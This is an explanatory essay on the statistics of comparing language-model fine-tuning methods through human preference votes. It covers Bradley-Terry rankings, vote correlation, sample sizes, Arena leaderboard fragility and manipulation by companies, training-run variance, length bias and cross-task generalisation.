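With more than two models, researchers usually turn the votes into one score per model. They use the same Bradley-Terry formula that relates rewards to choices in RLHF, with the models' scores in place of the rewards. Under this formula, DPO's 58% win rate corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32. Arena reports its scores on the Elo scale used in chess, where the chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)). A 100-point lead on that scale means winning 64% of the time, and DPO's 58% would be a lead of about 56 points.

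In Rafailov and colleagues' study, volunteers compared DPO with PPO and SFT with PPO, but never DPO with SFT. Bradley-Terry scores can predict the missing result because the model lets us multiply the odds from the other two comparisons. DPO beats PPO at odds of 58 to 42 and PPO beats SFT at 57 to 43, so DPO should beat SFT at about 1.83 to 1, or 65% of the time.

GPT-4's verdicts allow a rough check of such a prediction. DPO won 61% against the human-written Reddit summaries and PPO won 57%, so DPO should beat PPO 54% of the time. When GPT-4 compared the two directly, with the same instructions, DPO won 54%. The match is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the two tests used slightly different temperatures for DPO's summaries.

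The prediction works only if a single number per model is enough to describe judges' preferences. Zhang and Ranganath give the example of A beating B 60% of the time and B beating C 70% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, A must then beat C about 78% of the time, but real judges may prefer A to C at a different rate. They may even prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Such a cycle doesn't require anyone to be confused. Suppose a third of judges choose summaries by accuracy, a third by brevity and a third by style, and three models rank as follows:

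| What the judge goes by | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Brevity | C | A | B |
| Style | B | C | A |

A beats B on accuracy and brevity, so it wins two thirds of those votes. B beats C on accuracy and style, and C beats A on brevity and style, both by two to one. No set of scores can fit these results, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the formula fits the votes best by giving all three models the same score. It then predicts an even split in every matchup, though each went two to one.

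*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of the statistical literature, explains that systematic cycles can arise when different aspects of the things compared decide different comparisons. According to *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026), real comparison data frequently contain cycles. Its examples are animal hierarchies, competitive games and inconsistent human choices, so they don't show how common cycles are among language models. Cycles won't arise when one model is better in every respect. They are more likely among strong models that are good at different things, which are also the models people most want to rank.

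### How firm is 58%?

Two methods can be compared directly, without scores, by estimating how far the observed win rate might be from the true one. If the 272 votes between DPO and PPO were independent, the standard error would be √(0.58 × 0.42 / 272), or about 3.0 percentage points. A 95% interval would extend 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed 58%, from 52% to 64%.

However, the votes were not independent. Because of the missing volunteer, 125 of the 150 pairs of summaries had two votes and 25 had one. Two votes on the same pair both depend on which summary is better. If the two judges always agreed, the second vote would add no information, and the study would in effect have 150 votes.

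The volunteers' kappa of about 0.28 on this matchup shows how far the study was from that extreme. When two judges choose DPO equally often, kappa equals the correlation ρ between their votes on the same pair, so ρ is about 0.28 too.

Each of the 275 votes contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of the vote total, where p is DPO's win rate. Each of the 125 pairs with two votes adds a further 2ρp(1 − p), where ρ = 0.28 is the correlation between the two votes. The variance is therefore 1 + (250 × 0.28)/275, or about 1.25, times what it would be if the votes were independent. The standard error grows by the square root of this, from 3.0 points to about 3.4, and the interval becomes 51% to 65%. The 275 votes give about the same precision as 219 independent ones.

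DPO's lead still holds after this correction, but only narrowly. If judges had no overall preference, a lead at least this large for either method would occur about 2% of the time. Wrongly treating the votes as independent lowers that figure to just under 1%. Using a new pair of summaries for every vote would have given a narrower interval for the same effort, but Rafailov and colleagues could not then have measured how often people agree, which they needed to evaluate GPT-4 as a judge.

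The corrected interval is still calculated as if each volunteer had voted once. About eleven people seem to have cast 25 votes each, and some of them may have liked DPO's style more than others did. If the volunteers' individual rates of choosing DPO had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, the interval would widen to about 50% to 66% and no longer rule out a tie. With that much variation, it would be unremarkable for one volunteer to choose DPO half the time and another two thirds of the time. A spread of that size seems quite plausible, but checking it would require each volunteer's vote counts.

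Any interval calculated from these votes applies only to these two models summarising Reddit posts. It does not cover other training runs of the same two methods, or other tasks.

### How many votes a comparison needs

The number of votes needed depends mostly on how close the true win rate is to 50%. If δ is the distance between the two, a study needs about (1.96 + 1.28)² × 0.25 / δ² votes, or 2.63/δ², to have a 90% chance of finding a difference at the usual 5% significance level. For an 80% chance, it needs about 1.96/δ².

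| True win rate | Independent votes for an 80% chance | Independent votes for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 307 | 410 |
| 55% | 785 | 1,050 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 6,600 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of votes required. If two judges see almost every pair and agree as often as the Stanford volunteers did, the number of votes required rises by another 25%.

By this standard, the DPO study was small. If DPO's true win rate against PPO were 55%, a study with the equivalent of 217 independent votes would detect the difference only about three times in ten. It would need an observed win rate of about 57% to rule out a tie, so it would overstate any difference it detected. When researchers mostly publish clear wins from small studies, the published margins tend to be too large.

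*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) applies the same formula to existing datasets. On Arena, the winner took 60% or less of the votes in 17.6% of model pairs with at least 200 decided votes. The figure was 14.2% for a dataset of image comparisons and 41% for one of code comparisons. Most of these Arena pairs were not close, and the median winner took about 82% of the votes. But researchers improving a method step by step usually compare it with a similar method, and those comparisons are the most likely to be close.

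Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 votes to estimate the margin before running a full study. In one example, a model wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, which implies that the full study needs about 731 votes. The advice is sensible, but a 50-vote pilot has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the estimate of 731 could be badly wrong. Deciding in advance what difference would matter, and collecting enough votes to detect it, is safer.

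An inconclusive result is not evidence that two methods are equally good, as Lee also stresses. Showing that they are nearly equal requires a narrow confidence interval, and an interval of plus or minus two percentage points requires about 2,400 independent votes.

Better-chosen prompts could in principle reduce these numbers. Lee proves that when a difference is spread thinly over many kinds of prompt, no way of distributing votes among them does substantially better than sampling them in proportion. If only a few kinds of prompt separate the models, finding those first helps. Lee also argues that curated test sets such as MT-bench, which has 80 carefully written questions, produce wider margins than Arena's open prompts, but Lee's own figures don't clearly support this. The median winner took about 79% of votes on MT-bench, slightly less than on Arena, and the closest tenth of pairs were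 also closer on MT-bench. The two datasets cover different models, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

### Two votes out of 57,477

The top spot in a large public ranking can depend on very few votes, even when tens of thousands have been cast. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that removing two of 57,477 Arena votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4.

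Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so the study used an approximation to estimate how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models. It removed the most influential votes, then recalculated the scores exactly to confirm that the order had changed. In both of the removed votes, a top model had lost to a much weaker one, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such upsets have a large influence because a vote moves a Bradley-Terry score roughly in proportion to how unexpected it is. If a model is expected to win 95% of the time, a loss lowers its score about 19 times as much as a win raises it.

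MT-bench was much more robust. Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of 3,355 human votes, or 2.7%, to replace GPT-4 with Claude-v1 at the top. They suggest that its expert judges and carefully designed questions explain this. That may be part of the reason, but the MT-bench data include only six models, while Arena ranks dozens, and a larger group is more likely to have two models nearly tied at the top. Huang and colleagues also find that rankings are more sensitive where the scores are closer. In professional basketball, where crowdsourced judges don't decide the results, they could change the top team by removing 17 of 109,892 games.

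When Huang and colleagues removed 1% of votes at random instead, Arena's leader kept first place in 77 of 100 trials, and the leader of every other dataset kept it in all 100. They also tried the more cautious kind of ranking that Arena publishes, in which models share a rank if their confidence intervals overlap. With that ranking, they had to remove 29 votes instead of two to change which models shared first place.

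This suggests that the top two models on Arena were nearly tied and that nobody should have made much of their order. It doesn't show that differences between models on Arena are noise in general, because the share of votes one must remove to reverse a result mainly measures the size of the lead. Suppose a model wins 50.2% of a million independent votes. Removing 0.4% of the votes, all wins, would erase the lead, although it is four standard errors from zero and almost certainly real. In the DPO study, one would have to remove 45 of the 272 votes, or 17%, to put PPO ahead, yet that result is much less certain because there were so few votes.

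Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, reached similar results with a broader set of changes to the data. Carefully chosen changes to under 1% of votes replaced the top-ranked model on every language model leaderboard they tested except MT-bench. Making the new order hold with non-overlapping confidence intervals took 13 times as many changes on average. Random changes barely affected the ranking as a whole. These results fit the view that rankings are reliable when the gaps between models are large but uninformative when they are tiny.

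### How a third model can change the order of two others

Bradley-Terry rankings have another weakness that more votes won't remove. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that fitting one set of scores to pooled votes ranks the options by Borda count, which they define as an option's average chance of beating the other options. They assume unlimited data and equally frequent comparisons of every pair.

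When the scores fit the votes as well as possible, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, because otherwise raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. If every pair has the same number of votes, a model with a higher score always has more predicted wins, so ranking models by score gives the same order as ranking them by total wins.

When models are ranked by average win rate, the order of two models can depend on which others are included. Suppose A and B are the only models, and A ranks first with 55% of the votes. Then a model C is added, which gets 40% of the votes against A and 10% against B. A's average win rate is now (55 + 60)/2, or 57.5%, and B's is (45 + 90)/2, or 67.5%. B ranks first, although A beats both B and C and the votes between A and B have not changed.

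This can't happen if the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. With A ahead of B at 55% and B ahead of C at 90%, the model requires A to beat C about 92% of the time, not 60%, and A would then stay in first place. The reversal happens because a single score can't represent B being unusually good against C. Mixing judges who want different things is one common source of such data.

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect in a public dataset of over 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. Including or excluding one family of models, such as all versions of Claude, moved other models by one to four places relative to each other. Leaving out a family also removes many votes, which could itself change the ranking, so they compared these shifts with those from removing the same number of votes at random. Random removal explained some but not all of the movement.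 The most influential single model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had also taken part in the most comparisons. The theorem assumes that all pairs are compared equally often, but in Arena they are not, and a model's score depends partly on which opponents it meets most often.

Fleisig and colleagues are mainly concerned about deliberate manipulation. Economists and political scientists have long known that the Borda count is easy to exploit, and Fleisig and colleagues show in simulations that Arena-style rankings inherit this weakness. A determined company could move a model up by as many as 15 to 20 places with a single type of manipulation, though most models would move less. The researchers didn't test this on a live site. The effort required grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes, so Arena's main text ranking, which has over five million, would be harder to manipulate but not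 immune.

They also propose defences, including checking for suspicious voting patterns, giving each kind of prompt equal weight, and giving less weight to comparisons between low-ranked models. In their tests of one type of manipulation, the last of these cut the largest possible jump from 15 places to 8, while the average jump stayed about the same.

The simplest way to avoid this problem when comparing two fine-tuning methods is to have people compare them directly and to report that result by itself. Many studies instead compare each method with a common opponent, such as human-written answers, which has the same weakness as a pooled ranking. In the example with three models, someone who tested A and B only against C would find B far ahead, 90% to 60%, although judges who saw A and B side by side would prefer A. Rafailov and colleagues' 58% comes from a direct comparison, so this particular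 objection doesn't apply to it.

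## Whether the fine-tuning method caused the difference

DPO's 58% win rate against PPO came from comparing two particular models, but people cite it as a result about the two methods. The argument from votes to alignment assumes, as its third premise, that the method caused the difference. The lead could also have come from a lucky training run, a badly tuned PPO model, longer answers, or a choice about which results to report.

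### Luck in training

Two training runs with the same method and data produce different models because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples and, in PPO, the answers sampled from the model. A number called the seed determines these choices, so researchers can repeat a run with a new seed to see how much the result changes.

Ziegler and colleagues left error bars off their plots of how often people preferred their fine-tuned models because they had no estimate of the randomness across training runs, which they considered the largest source of variance. They also found that runs with the same penalty β but different seeds sometimes drifted different distances from the starting model, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore adjusted β throughout training, raising it when the model had drifted too far and lowering it when it had not drifted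 enough.

More votes on the same two models don't help with this problem. Suppose the win rate varied with a standard deviation of two percentage points across repeated runs of DPO, and by the same amount across repeated runs of PPO. The standard error of DPO's 58%, already 3.4 points after allowing for repeated votes on the same pair, would rise to about 4.4. The 95% interval would then run from 49% to 67%, which includes a tie. Even with unlimited votes on these two models, the margin of error would be about ±5.5 points. The two-point figure is illustrative, since nobody has repeated the training runs and had human judges evaluate all the resulting models.

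Recent studies often repeat training but mostly use automatic scores. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), on choosing training data for a version of DPO, reports the mean and variance over several seeds. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) compares a new algorithm with two older ones and finds that the new algorithm's scores vary across three seeds by much less than its lead. Three runs are enough to reveal a very unstable method, but they give an imprecise estimate of the variation. If results are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate.

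### A badly tuned opponent

Every fine-tuning method has settings to choose, such as the size of each update. Researchers who propose a new method usually know its settings well and have less reason to spend weeks improving the method they compare it with.

Rafailov and colleagues tried a public model that others had trained with PPO on the same dialogue dataset, but couldn't find a prompt or temperature at which it did better than Pythia-2.8B, a base model with no fine-tuning. Something had probably gone wrong with that model, so a win over it would have been poor evidence about PPO. As a stand-in for PPO, they sensibly sampled 128 answers to each prompt from an SFT model and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Their dialogue results therefore include no working PPO model.

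Rafailov and colleagues made a fairer comparison in their summarisation study, where DPO and PPO started from the same SFT model and PPO was evaluated at its best temperature. They also did little to tune DPO's β, so they may have understated what DPO can do. However, it is unclear how close their PPO model came to the best that PPO can do.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, asked why PPO did poorly in academic comparisons when the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude used it successfully. They took a standard version of PPO and made three changes:

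- They rescaled the training signal in each batch of answers to a common range (advantage normalisation).
- They used many more answers for each update than the original 64.
- They let the reference model, from which PPO penalises drift, slowly follow the model in training.

The table shows the effect on APPS, a set of programming problems with automatic tests. The models had 34 billion parameters, and a problem counts as solved if any of five attempts passes. Iterative DPO trains the model on programs it has written, which the tests label as right or wrong.

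| Training | Introductory problems solved |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 38.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% |
| Standard PPO | 18.0% |
| PPO with advantage normalisation | 38.1% |
| PPO with larger batches as well | 42.3% |
| PPO with all three changes | 44.4% |

A researcher who compared iterative DPO with standard PPO would have concluded that DPO was far better, but would have concluded the opposite after making all three changes to PPO.

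The changes mattered much less for dialogue. PPO's average score from a separate reward model rose only from 0.706 to 0.718, while ordinary DPO scored 0.611, so PPO was ahead even before the retuning. When GPT-4 compared the dialogue answers directly, it preferred PPO's 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with the rest tied. Without ties, PPO won 58%, the same share that DPO won among the Stanford volunteers. The task, models and judge were all different, so the two results don't contradict each other, but it is hard to attribute either 58% to the methods alone.

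DPO can also be the poorly prepared method in a comparison. On a safety dataset, the first DPO model that Xu and colleagues trained gave safe answers 55% of the time, against 99.5% for PPO. Training the starting model further on safe answers raised DPO's rate to 72%. Removing pairs with two unsafe answers raised it to 81%, and removing pairs with two safe answers raised it to 96%, though this last step made the model much less helpful.

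Xu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect problems with DPO. Suppose a model can give three answers, and the preference data contain a single comparison, in which the first answer beat the second. DPO's objective is fully satisfied once the second answer has zero probability, even if most of the probability has moved to the third answer, which nobody has judged and the starting model never gave. PPO avoids this because its penalty for drifting from the starting model applies to whatever the model writes.

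This may explain why their DPO model solved no problems on a harder programming test and wrote many meaningless snippets of code. But one would also expect a score of zero from a failed training run, so this result deserves the same suspicion as the public PPO model's failure to beat Pythia.

### When the data and reward model matter more

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) kept more of the set-up fixed. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with DPO and with PPO on each of five preference datasets and tested the results on 11 automatic benchmarks. PPO had the higher average score on all five datasets, by a mean of 0.7 points. The choice of data mattered far more. With DPO, average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

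The 0.7-point difference is also an average of quite different results. PPO led by 2.9 points on coding, while DPO led by 2.5 on truthfulness. PPO's 2.3-point lead on safety came almost entirely from one dataset of votes collected on Arena in 2023, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores were within a point.

PPO and DPO also differ in more than one respect, so even a clean win for one of them doesn't show which difference caused it. PPO is online, meaning the model learns from answers it writes during training, while ordinary DPO is offline and learns only from stored pairs of answers. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) bases its comparison of fine-tuning procedures on this distinction. In the dialogue experiment by Xu and colleagues, iterative DPO, which trained on the model's own answers as labelled by a reward model, scored 0.678,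 closing about 60% of the gap between ordinary DPO and PPO. Much of PPO's advantage there may have come from training on the model's own answers rather than from the reinforcement learning algorithm.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that neither RLHF nor DPO is better in general. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the result depends on what the reward model and the language model can represent. If the reward model can capture people's true preferences but the language model is too limited to act on them optimally, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. If only the reward model is limited, DPO has the advantage. If both are limited, either method can do better.

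Experiments with a small language model, using an online version of DPO and three seeds, produced wins for each method. To weaken a network, part of it was frozen so that training could not change that part.

RLHF can have a further advantage when data is limited. Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which preferences depend on only k of the d features that describe an answer. After n comparisons, the reward model's error is roughly proportional to k·log(d)/n, while DPO's is proportional to d/n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, these are about 69/n and 1,000/n, ignoring constants. It is unclear whether real preferences depend on so few features.

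Shi and colleagues use their theory to suggest that DPO beat PPO in Rafailov and colleagues' experiment on movie reviews because PPO's reward model was weak. This can't be the whole explanation, because DPO also did better than a version of PPO that received the true reward. Poor optimisation by PPO seems likely to be part of the explanation, even though Rafailov and colleagues made some effort to tune it for that experiment.

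### Length

A method can also win votes by making answers longer. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that their RLHF models wrote longer summaries. At 6.7 billion parameters, people preferred the RLHF model's summaries to human-written ones more often than they did the SFT model's, and length explained about a third of that gap. Controlling for length lowered the RLHF models' win rate against human-written summaries by about five percentage points, but the largest model still won about 65% of the time.

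A common way to control for length is to fit a logistic regression to the votes. It models the log-odds that model A wins as a constant plus b times the difference in length, so the constant gives A's estimated win rate at equal length. Suppose A wins 70% of votes, its summaries are always ten words longer, and each extra word adds 0.03 to the log-odds. A 70% win rate corresponds to log-odds of 0.85. Subtracting 0.30 for the ten words leaves 0.55, or a win rate of about 63%.

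In this example, the figure of 0.03 would have to come from comparisons other than the votes on A, because the difference in length never varied in those votes. More generally, if one model's answers are nearly always longer, the estimate at equal length relies on extrapolation.

Length control removes a bias if the extra words are padding that judges mistake for thoroughness, but it removes part of what makes A better if A's summaries are longer because they include an important fact that B's leave out. The regression can't distinguish these cases because it has no information about the content of the extra words. When judges in Stiennon and colleagues' study rated separate qualities of the summaries, the RLHF models did better on all of them, particularly coverage, which is how much of the post's important information a summary includes. Covering more information usually takes more words,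 so some of the third that Stiennon and colleagues attribute to length is probably real quality.

Whether to control for length therefore depends on the question. Someone choosing a model to use as it is should look at the raw win rate, provided that the judges read the answers as carefully as its users would. Someone who wants to know whether a method teaches a model to write better at a given length needs the length-controlled win rate. A cleaner solution is to give both models the same word limit before collecting votes. Stiennon and colleagues similarly kept only human-written summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words).

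Length is probably not why DPO beat PPO among the Stanford volunteers. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 47% of the time when asked which summary was better, but 54% when also asked which was more concise. This suggests that DPO's summaries were, if anything, more concise than PPO's.

### Reporting the best of many attempts

Suppose a team trains 20 variants of a model, each with a true win rate of 50% against a fixed opponent, and collects 200 votes on each. Each measured win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The highest of 20 such results will on average be about 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the team can expect its highest-scoring variant to win nearly 57% of its votes. If the team reports only this variant, it will seem to have made an improvement, but the same variant would win 50% on average in a new round of voting.

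Variants usually differ in quality, so the one with the highest score tends to be partly better and partly lucky. A new test removes only the effect of luck. The real difference in quality can still mislead people about the methods. A team that tries 20 versions of its own method and one of its rival's will tend to find a better version of its own, even if the methods are equally good.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that this kind of selection was happening on Arena. Companies could test unreleased models there under anonymous names and didn't have to publish the scores. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues identified 27 private variants that Meta tested shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic labs. They also showed in a simulation that a company whose models are weaker on average can outrank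 a stronger competitor by testing several variants and publishing the best.

Singh and colleagues, most of whom worked at Cohere, also ran a test on the live site. Cohere enters its own models on Arena, and the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of them without telling Arena. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

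Arena, then called LMArena, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. This is true, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company can gain from noise by publishing the higher score and withholding the lower one.

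The size of the gain is also disputed. In their text, Singh and colleagues give two figures for what seems to be the same simulation, a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants and about 50 from testing 20. LMArena replied that these figures depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differed. Its own simulation, with identical variants, gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes, the standard error of a score is about 6 points on Arena's scale, and the best of 50 results should be about 2.25 standard errors above the mean, or 14 points. Further votes would shrink this gain towards zero.

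*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note by Arena's researchers that accompanied the reply, argues that the simulation confuses luck with real differences between variants, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. The first point is correct, and someone choosing a product has no reason to care how many versions the company discarded. But the number of attempts matters to anyone who uses the ranking to judge which company has better methods. LMArena says every company may test as many variants as its system can handle, but in practice large companies can afford to train and submit many more than small ones.

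### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, a model listed as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" took second place on Arena, but the public could not download that version. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta had customised the model "to optimize for human preference" and should have made this clearer. According to Tweakers' *Meta gebruikte aparte versie van Llama 4 om hoog te scoren*, Meta acknowledged using a separate version, which it had mentioned in the small print beside its benchmark result, and Arena had no explicit rule against doing so.

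The score may have been accurate for the experimental model, but people read it as a score for the public one. New votes would not have corrected this error. Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's matchups and added the public version to the site.

Arena has since tightened its rules. Under its September 2025 policy, LMArena (2025) marks the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. A company that wants a score on the leaderboard before the public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, under the policy that Arena (2026) last updated in April. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can be tested again. These rules address lucky scores and swapped models but do less about unequal numbers of attempts. To address that problem, Singh and colleagues had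 proposed a public limit on the number of variants tested, such as three at a time, and permanent publication of every score.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

In a project called Preference Proxy Evaluations, Arena's researchers used a better design for comparing reward models. They started from one base model, trained it with one method, and changed only the reward model. They collected 12,190 human votes on the resulting models. Apart from luck in training, only the reward model can explain a difference in those votes. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) uses the same design to compare preference datasets, keeping the DPO training procedure fixed and changing only the dataset, but without a large human vote.

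A comparison of two fine-tuning methods should give both the same starting model, preference data and limits on answer length. Researchers should tune the other settings separately for each method, because identical settings can favour one of them. In Xu and colleagues' tests, for example, batches of 64 answers badly hurt PPO on programming problems, so requiring both methods to use them would favour whichever one tolerates small batches. To keep the tuning fair, researchers should try a similar number of settings for each method and choose among them by the same rule.

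Researchers should also choose the settings on different prompts from those in the final test, because choosing them on the test prompts would inflate the winner's score. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) is a good example. Its DPO and PPO baselines use the settings and stage of training that won most often against the SFT model on held-out prompts, regardless of their test scores. It then reports the average win rate and its spread across three training seeds.

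Computing power is harder to equalise fairly. PPO uses more of it than DPO for the same preference data because it needs a reward model and keeps generating new answers during training. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* gives each method the same number of prompts and training rounds, then reports a separate comparison with equal computing power. Both comparisons are reasonable. A method that wins only the first is better only for developers who are short of data, while one that wins only the second is better only for those short of computing power.

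Repeating the training runs takes more computation but doesn't require more votes. Rafailov and colleagues could have trained five models with each method and spread the same 272 votes across them. If runs vary by two points, as in the earlier illustration, this would have narrowed the interval for DPO's win rate from 49–67% to about 51–65%.

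## What a result on one task says about other tasks

DPO's 58% win rate against PPO came from one task, summarizing Reddit posts. The fourth premise of the argument from votes to alignment is that such a difference holds on other tasks. Researchers can test this by giving the trained models unfamiliar prompts, or by retraining with each method on data for another task. A claim about methods depends mainly on the results of retraining, because people wouldn't use a model trained only on Reddit summaries to write code. Most of the evidence, however, comes from tests with unfamiliar prompts.

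### Why summarisation came first

Stiennon and colleagues chose summarisation in 2020 partly because automatic measures of summary quality were poor. The usual measure, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one. Its rankings matched human judges' preferences on about 57% of pairs of summaries from SFT models and about 50% of pairs from an RLHF model, which is no better than chance.

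Researchers therefore needed human judges, and short summaries suit them because a judge can check one against the post without looking anything up. Stiennon and colleagues trained on Reddit posts rather than the more common CNN/DailyMail news articles because simply copying sentences from the article does too well on news. Their judges preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary supplied with it. The team also released 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries, which made the task convenient for later researchers.

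The features that make summaries easy to judge also limit what they can show about other tasks. The post contains all the necessary facts, so the task doesn't test whether a model invents facts when it has no source. A summary is a single reply, so the model can't lose track of what a user said twenty messages earlier. Few if any posts call for a refusal. Code can look good but fail when run, and when a model acts through tools, for example by editing files or booking a flight, the result matters more than the message describing it.

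### More votes cannot replace more tasks

Suppose we want a method's average win rate over some population of tasks. We draw k tasks at random and spread n independent votes evenly among them. The variance of the estimate is then roughly

σ²/k + p(1 − p)/n,

where p is the average win rate and σ is the standard deviation of the true win rate between tasks. Extra votes shrink only the second term.

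If σ is 8 percentage points, a study of one task can estimate the average across tasks only to within about 16 points either way, however many people vote. DPO's 58% would then be compatible with an average anywhere from 42% to 74%. The margin for predicting the result on one other task is wider, about 22 points, because that task has its own deviation from the average.

The next table spreads the 272 votes of the DPO study over different numbers of tasks, again with σ at 8 points.

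| Tasks | Votes per task | Margin of error for the average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 272 | ±17 points |
| 4 | 68 | ±10 points |
| 16 | 17 | ±7 points |

Collecting 17 votes on each of 16 tasks gives a far better estimate of the average result across tasks than collecting 272 votes on summaries alone, though 17 votes are too few to learn much about any one task.

Education researchers developed this kind of calculation for school tests. Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, had 186 pupils do three science tasks, such as comparing how well paper towels absorb water and finding out which surroundings sow bugs prefer. Most of the measurement error came from the choice of tasks, since pupils who did well on one often did poorly on another. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments* later pointed out that pupils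 usually do each task only once, so an apparent difference between tasks may come from pupils having good and bad days. Comparisons of fine-tuning methods have the same problem if researchers train only one model per method and task, because a lucky training run then looks like an effect of the task.

The same algebra applies whenever a study samples too few of something. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) applies it to language models that score answers one at a time. With only one such judge, adding test questions cannot raise reliability above a fixed limit.

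The 8 points are an assumption, and human preference studies rarely cover enough tasks to check it. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, offer a rough comparison if languages are treated as tasks. They gave four models the same kind of reading questions in several languages and scored the answers automatically. A model's score varied between languages with a standard deviation of 5 to 12 points, but repeated tests within one language varied by only about 1 point. Clarus-7B's lead over TowerInstruct-7B ranged from 20 points in Hindi to −6 points in German. These models differ in much more than their fine-tuning, so the gap between two methods applied to the same starting model should usually vary less.

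The formula also assumes that researchers draw tasks at random. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) makes the same assumption when it argues that testing on many tasks gives stronger guarantees about unseen ones. But researchers tend to pick tasks that are easy to score. A margin of error calculated from sixteen short writing tasks does not reliably apply to software repairs that take a model several hours.

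### Retraining on a second task

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) used many methods to fine-tune 2-billion-parameter models, separately for TL;DR and for helpful and harmless dialogue. Every method had the same budget for tuning its settings. A 7-billion-parameter model then compared each resulting model's answers with the SFT model's on 200 prompts.

The table shows PPO and the seven methods with the highest win rates on TL;DR. GRPO is related to PPO and scores each answer against the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. IPO and GPO are related to DPO, which appears here in an online version. REINFORCE is an older, simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, and best-of-N cloning trains a model to copy the best of several sampled answers.

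| Method | Win rate against SFT, TL;DR | Win rate against SFT, dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68% | 58% |
| GPO | 64% | 49% |
| REINFORCE | 64% | 67% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

Across all the methods in the study, win rates on the two tasks have a correlation of about 0.76. Win rates on summaries were therefore a decent way to identify methods that hardly work, but a poor way to choose among the leaders. DPO and IPO tied on summaries, but DPO kept its full advantage over SFT in dialogue, while IPO lost almost all of its. With 200 prompts per task, a difference of about 10 points between two win rates could be chance, but IPO's win rate fell by 18 points from summaries to dialogue.

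These figures also suggest that the gap between two typical methods varies between tasks with a standard deviation of roughly 5 points, after subtracting the noise expected from 200 prompts. Testing on one task would then leave a margin of about 9 points instead of 16. The 5-point estimate may well be too low. It comes from only two tasks, and Spangher and colleagues put their automatic judge's accuracy at 70%. A judge that often errs at random makes real differences look smaller.

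In this study, DPO was ahead of PPO by about 10 points on both tasks. Ivison and colleagues, who trained on general preference data, found PPO slightly ahead on average and DPO ahead on truthfulness. The two studies used different tuning and data, so the difference in tasks is not the only possible reason they disagree.

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) used five methods to train 1.5-billion-parameter models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and then tested the same models on other problems. Accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 38.7% to 58.0%, a spread of 19.3 points. The spread was 0.54 points on MATH, a harder mathematics test, and 0.47 points on general reasoning tests.

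Li also points out that the order changed on MATH, where the worst method on GSM8K came second. With 5,000 problems and accuracy near 27%, each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the new order is almost no evidence that the methods rank differently on MATH. Li concludes that the choice of method is irrelevant outside the training distribution. That is true for these models, since no method moved the general average more than 0.3 points from its value before training. But a comparison of models that have barely changed can't show which method would work best for training on general reasoning.

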